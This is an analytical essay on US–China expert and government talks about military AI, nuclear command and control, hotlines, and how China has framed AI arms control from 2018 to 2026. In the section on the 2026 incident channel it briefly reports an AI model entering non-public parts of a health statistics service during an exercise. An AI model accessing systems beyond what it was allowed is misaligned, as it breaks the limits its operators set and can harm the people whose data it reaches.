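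The difference would matter if a commander switched on an air-defence battery for one hour over one stretch of coast, and its software selected and fired at incoming drones without further approval. The commander might satisfy the Pentagon's rule by judging beforehand that no civilian aircraft would enter the area. A rule that required a person to approve every shot would forbid this use of the battery. If the two governments pledged "human control" without agreeing on which rule they meant, one could deploy the battery in good faith and the other could accuse it of breaking the pledge.

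A similar gap exists for autonomous weapons. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can stop it. A weapon that an operator can stop would probably fall below "fully automated", the top level of Fu's scale. A ban on that level alone would then not cover many of the weapons that Americans call autonomous.

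The American experts define strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. Unlike Li Bin's definition, theirs leaves out arms racing. If the American Golden Dome defences gave neither country a reason to attack but led China to build several hundred more missiles, the situation would be stable under the American definition but not under Li's.

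### The proposals of 2026

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In the CISS collection of June 2026, he notes that both governments guard these systems too closely to allow much transparency. He proposes instead that experts divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify what could go wrong at each, and then look for red lines both governments could accept. AI that predicts when a radar needs repair, for example, would raise different problems from AI that alerts a president to incoming missiles.

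In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the joint paper to which Sun contributed, Sisson traces how a technical failure or a government's use of AI could set off a military crisis. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who has led the American team, gives a stronger reason in his reply to her why a total ban would fail. Military and civilian networks may contain much the same software, and an outside observer can hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets.

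In his contribution to that paper, Sun says that nuclear command must keep a person either "in the loop", where the machine waits for a human decision, or "on the loop", where it acts unless a person stops it. The second arrangement may be acceptable for some supporting tasks, but using it for a launch order would fall short of the pledge Xi and Biden made in 2024.

Qi Haotian, who also writes about the threat to second-strike forces, proposes a communication channel with a deliberately small job. The two governments would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and would leave blame for later. A short template would fix in advance what they exchange:

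- the time window of the incident
- the affected sector
- how confident the sender is, so far, about who or what caused it
- any signs that someone has faked the data
- the steps taken to stop it spreading

During a crisis over Taiwan, software defending an American satellite network might start probing Chinese ground stations that also serve China's nuclear forces. Washington could tell Beijing when the probing began, that it had not ordered the probing, and that engineers had disconnected the software. Chinese commanders would then have an explanation other than a deliberate attack, but they would have to consider that an attacker could send the same message. Even an honest report would show a rival where a system is weak by naming the affected sector.

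Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Jiang made further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, about two weeks before the September 2026 summit. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could not easily tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

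Jiang proposes red lines against letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, and he would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a military hotline for AI incidents because one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country's software might treat the response as an attack before anyone understood what was happening. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The dialogue evidently still lacks a shared definition after years of work on parallel glossaries.

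These red lines restrict who or what may start an attack, but they would still allow a general to order an AI-enabled cyberattack on China's nuclear command system. Under Kahl's proposal, which goes further, both sides would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That would address Jiang's fear that China's launchers might survive but never receive an order to fire. None of these proposals would stop the United States from using AI to search for the launchers, which is the oldest part of the Chinese worry.

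Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping such pledges, because the victim of a cyberattack cannot see whether a person or a program started it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the incident channel agreed at the September summit as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misreading without limiting weapons. Lonergan notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. Most of the proposals from the dialogue's participants are also such measures and also lack enforcement and verification.

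### Would Beijing answer the hotline?

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is much use in a crisis. She points to February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. According to AsiaOne, she argues that junior officers in China's rigid hierarchy cannot take the initiative, and that nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

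The usual Cold War precedent is the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but it does not address the problem Freeman describes, in which officials could communicate at once and choose not to. The link sped up messages between two leaders who wanted to communicate. Dong Ting writes in the CISS collection that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. Washington and Moscow later used the link during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973.

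Qi's template might help a little, because China's leaders could approve it in advance and order duty officers to send it without asking again. A channel can also work in one direction, so if American software misbehaved, Washington could send its explanation whether or not anyone in Beijing replied. A malfunction in a Chinese system would be harder to handle, because Beijing would have to speak first and American commanders might have only minutes to judge what they were seeing. Unless Chinese leaders delegate the authority to send the template beforehand, Freeman's objection stands, and a new hotline would be useful mostly for incidents that unfold over days.

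### Influence on the two governments

Participants most often cite the Xi–Biden pledge of November 2024 on human control of nuclear use as evidence that the dialogue matters. The teams had agreed on the same principle months earlier, and Kahl spoke of this with pride in the Brookings webinar. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further and attributed the progress to the publication of a common glossary.

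Forrest's claim is doubtful. The glossaries are separate documents, and the American one had been public for less than three months when the presidents met. Kahl's version is more plausible, because the teams' agreement could have shown each government that the other could accept the principle. But both men have an interest in the dialogue's success, and neither described how the idea reached the two presidents.

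R. David Edelman, another American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. This makes sensitive subjects easier to raise, but a government that adopted an idea would have little reason to say where it came from. His colleague Ryan Hass described the dialogue's progress as "very jagged" and said that in some meetings it felt as if nothing moved.

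Neither government has publicly endorsed the September 2026 proposals. The incident channel the two presidents agreed on later that month resembles Jiang's hotline, but Qi and others had suggested similar channels earlier, and the resemblance does not show whose suggestion, if anyone's, the negotiators used.

Chinese participants are fairly modest about results. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that the talks had built understanding and trust among the experts themselves, but that tension between the two countries had limited progress. Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", though he gives no example. He then calls for breaking through "bureaucratic barriers" so that the findings reach military decision-makers, which suggests that many findings have not reached them.

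## How Chinese officials have framed AI arms control, 2018 to 2026

Chinese officials took positions on AI weapons before the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue began, mainly at UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

### A ban with a narrow target

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, notes that China's next position paper, in April 2018, omitted this support. Days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation nonetheless announced that it wanted a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to campaigners cited in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity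 and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so countries could still develop and build such weapons. On the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

A ban on use alone is not unusual, and the blinding-laser protocol does not forbid development either. China's definition of the weapons limited the proposal much more. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the five features that the 2018 paper treated as essential:

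- the weapon carries a large enough charge to kill
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

Most people would call a drone that recognises tanks and attacks them without human approval an autonomous weapon, even if an operator could call it back. The Chinese definition would exclude this drone because the operator can stop it and because it attacks only tanks. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed regardless of target, and international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The proposed ban would therefore have restricted China, or anyone else, very little.

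In a working paper for the same talks, China (2022) defended its emphasis on definitions. It argued that because AI has both civilian and military uses, a broader discussion would make agreement harder. This is a good reason for a clear definition, but a clear definition could still cover the tank-hunting drone.

### The 2021 position paper

In December 2021, China widened its position from one class of weapon to military AI as a whole. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper at a review conference of the same treaty, calling it China's first proposal for regulating military AI. In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), China calls on countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It also warns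 of miscalculation, escalation and damage to "global strategic balance and stability".

That is as close as the paper comes to the scholars' fear that American AI could expose China's mobile launchers. It does not mention nuclear weapons. The call for restraint would mostly constrain the leading power, since a country that is behind gives up little by renouncing an absolute advantage. All countries remain free to build "advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence, and the paper gives no criteria for distinguishing that from the pursuit of absolute advantage. Beijing would probably see American software for finding Chinese launchers as a pursuit of absolute advantage, while Washington would call it damage limitation.

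In its 2021 paper, China says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries should try to ensure "human suspension at any time". A weapon that an operator can switch off meets this standard and also falls outside the 2018 definition, so the proposed ban would not cover it. This could include an air-defence battery that fires at drones without approval for each shot. The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao wants people to have demonstrable control, which is a stricter standard than his government's.

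The paper also recommends "tiered and categorized regulation", which resembles the five levels of autonomy Fu Ying had published a year earlier. The resemblance does not show that officials took the idea from the dialogue.

China's call to "remove man-made barriers in the field of science and technology" most obviously applies to American export controls on advanced chips, which can be used to train a translation program or a targeting program. Washington uses these controls partly to slow Chinese military AI. Beijing is therefore calling for restraint in weapons while objecting to one of the main tools the United States uses to restrain China.

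### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 white paper

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is mostly about civilian AI. In its one sentence on weapons, China again asks major countries in particular to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude". China devotes more space to opposing "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and to supporting talks within the UN on a new institution to govern AI. Its UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General in a letter five days after the announcement (China, 2023).

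The Chinese military uses the same language. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* translates remarks by Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesman, who urged major countries to be prudent and said weapons should always remain under human control. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. For Beijing, sovereignty and territorial security include Taiwan, so it could invoke this principle against American AI used to defend the island.

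In April 2025 China answered a UN request for views with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It repeated the call not to seek absolute advantage and added that countries should not undermine "the legitimate security interests of others". In November 2025 the government published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The white paper again demanded human control, a leading role for the UN and an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". It promised that China would not take part in an AI arms race, but also stated that China was building up its own military AI.

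China's demands have barely changed since 2021, but the wording on human control has become less specific. Neither 2025 text repeats the 2021 paper's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which was one of the few an engineer could have tested. The government cites the 2021 paper with approval in both texts, so it has not withdrawn the requirement.

The white paper is more explicit about nuclear deterrence. It lists AI with missile defence, space and cyber technology among the developments "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic" and challenging strategic stability. Chinese scholars had made that connection for years, and the government now makes it too, in general terms. The passage does not mention launchers or satellite images, so it confirms that Beijing sees a link between AI and the nuclear balance, but not that officials accept the scholars'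 detailed argument.

### Responsible use and the balance of power

The United States took a different approach in February 2023, when it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Governments that join make a non-binding promise to follow practices such as testing their systems, training operators and having senior officials review risky uses. Dozens of countries joined, but China did not.

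Chinese officials object to who writes such rules. In the white paper, they reject "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by groups of countries and say these cannot replace universal norms. Their own texts are no more binding than the American declaration, so the dispute is less about legal force than it appears.

The two approaches also address different dangers. An American program to find mobile launchers could meet every standard in the declaration and still threaten China's second-strike forces, and the threat would grow as the program became more effective. The Chinese call for restraint does address that problem, but it doesn't include a limit that anyone could apply.

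China endorsed the call to action at the first international summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint agreed at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

China has kept a lower profile at the UN than its support for UN rules might suggest. In 2024 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the UN record does not list China among the opponents or abstainers. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar text and warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also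 voted no. Because Washington opposed even a UN exchange of views, China could present itself as the defender of multilateral rules without giving up much.

### Human control over nuclear use

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

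Six months later, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording that Lonergan quotes. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase China had used in its 2021 paper.

The pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could still leave warning, intelligence and the choice of targets to AI. It also does not restrict AI-guided conventional weapons or cyberattacks aimed at nuclear forces.

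The United States had already made a broader unilateral commitment. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the Biden administration said that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover much of the warning and intelligence that the Lima statement omits. The Seoul blueprint, which China declined to endorse two months before the Lima statement, contained similar language.

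The UN General Assembly adopted a still broader text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, identifies it as resolution 80/23 and lists China among the 44 states that abstained. According to the UN record, the resolution's operative text demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.

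China abstained on the resolution, while the other four recognised nuclear powers, Britain, France, Russia and the United States, voted against it. Abstaining let China avoid both voting against human control and accepting a duty that would cover its warning and communications systems. In Lima it had accepted a promise about the final decision, but it did not endorse broader ones in Seoul or at the UN. This suggests that Beijing wants to remain free to use AI in the rest of its nuclear command system, where Chinese authors see a role for it. But China may have had other reasons for not endorsing the Seoul blueprint, which covered many subjects and came from outside the UN.

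### The 2026 summits

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at trade talks in New York. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

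At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Lonergan quotes the White House version.

| | Chinese version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | a dialogue on artificial intelligence | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
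| Subject | AI-related risks and benefits | risks and benefits related to SI |
| Channel | for "AI-related incidents" | for "SI incidents" |
| Next round | in November | by November |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese statements still used the usual term. The difference is probably cosmetic, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Chinese officials' account of the leaders' meeting also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the Lima pledge because it covers all AI, but vaguer because it doesn't specify any decision that a person must make.

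EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government has said publicly which incidents would require a report, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It also mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model entered a Chinese hospital's records in the same way, Washington might regard it as a matter for the company, but if the model entered a network that Chinese missile units also used, Beijing could mistake it for the start of an attack. The published terms do not specify whether either case would call for a warning.

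ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. It is unclear from the public statements how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. A fault in military software might fall under either, and officers would need to know before a crisis began which one to use.

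The trade channel has advantages because Bessent and He already met regularly and had political backing. But they also negotiate tariffs, and either side could hold up AI talks to win trade concessions. In Beijing, the experts on nuclear weapons and military AI work elsewhere, notably in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles China's papers on the subject. The more Treasury and trade officials shape the agenda, the more likely it is to concern commercial AI models instead of missile warning or attacks on nuclear command systems.

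Bessent expected the two sides to use the November round to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

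It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Two days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. Xi again said that AI should always remain under human control, and Trump proposed cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a round of the AI dialogue.

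The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The term is used here in its broad Chinese sense of steady relations overall. Xi spoke of trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan under that heading, and the account does not mention nuclear weapons. The plan could improve the political climate for nuclear talks, but it is not an agreement about nuclear forces.

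### Verification and transparency

Lonergan does not count the new dialogue and incident channel as arms control because they lack verification and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. The same is true of the Lima pledge. Bessent described the aim of the incident channel as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

China has a long-standing reason to be wary of transparency. If both countries published the positions of their nuclear missiles, the United States could threaten most of China's, while China would have far too few weapons to do the same. AI gives China more reason to be wary. Detailed records of how launchers move would help train software to predict where they will go. An inspector who examined China's warning software might also learn which false signals would deceive it.

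In the white paper, the government says that openness must take each country's security environment into account and remain voluntary, and that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It gives a no-first-use policy as the best example. It does not say outright that transparency exposes the weaker side. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought the document was never likely to reveal much about China's arsenal.

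The argument for secrecy is persuasive for launcher positions and the inner workings of warning systems, but it does not justify silence about everything else. Commercial satellites have photographed the silo fields, so secrecy no longer hides where they are. China could state that no machine may issue or transmit a launch order without human approval, which would tell an attacker almost nothing about where China's weapons are. In the white paper's passage on nuclear command, the government says that units obey the Central Military Commission and does not mention AI.

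China accepts some forms of arms control verification. It had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It also supports a verifiable treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons, and it notifies Russia of missile launches under a bilateral agreement. Chemical inspectors can count containers and take samples, but a military can change its software an hour after an inspector leaves. Useful inspections of military AI would therefore be hard to design, even if China were willing to accept them.

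The weakest part of China's official position is its reliance on stated intentions. Chinese experts did not accept such assurances about American missile defences, and American officials have as much reason to doubt China's assurances about no first use. But the United States is in a poor position to press the point, because it voted against both UN resolutions in 2025 and has not offered to let China verify any limit on American military AI.
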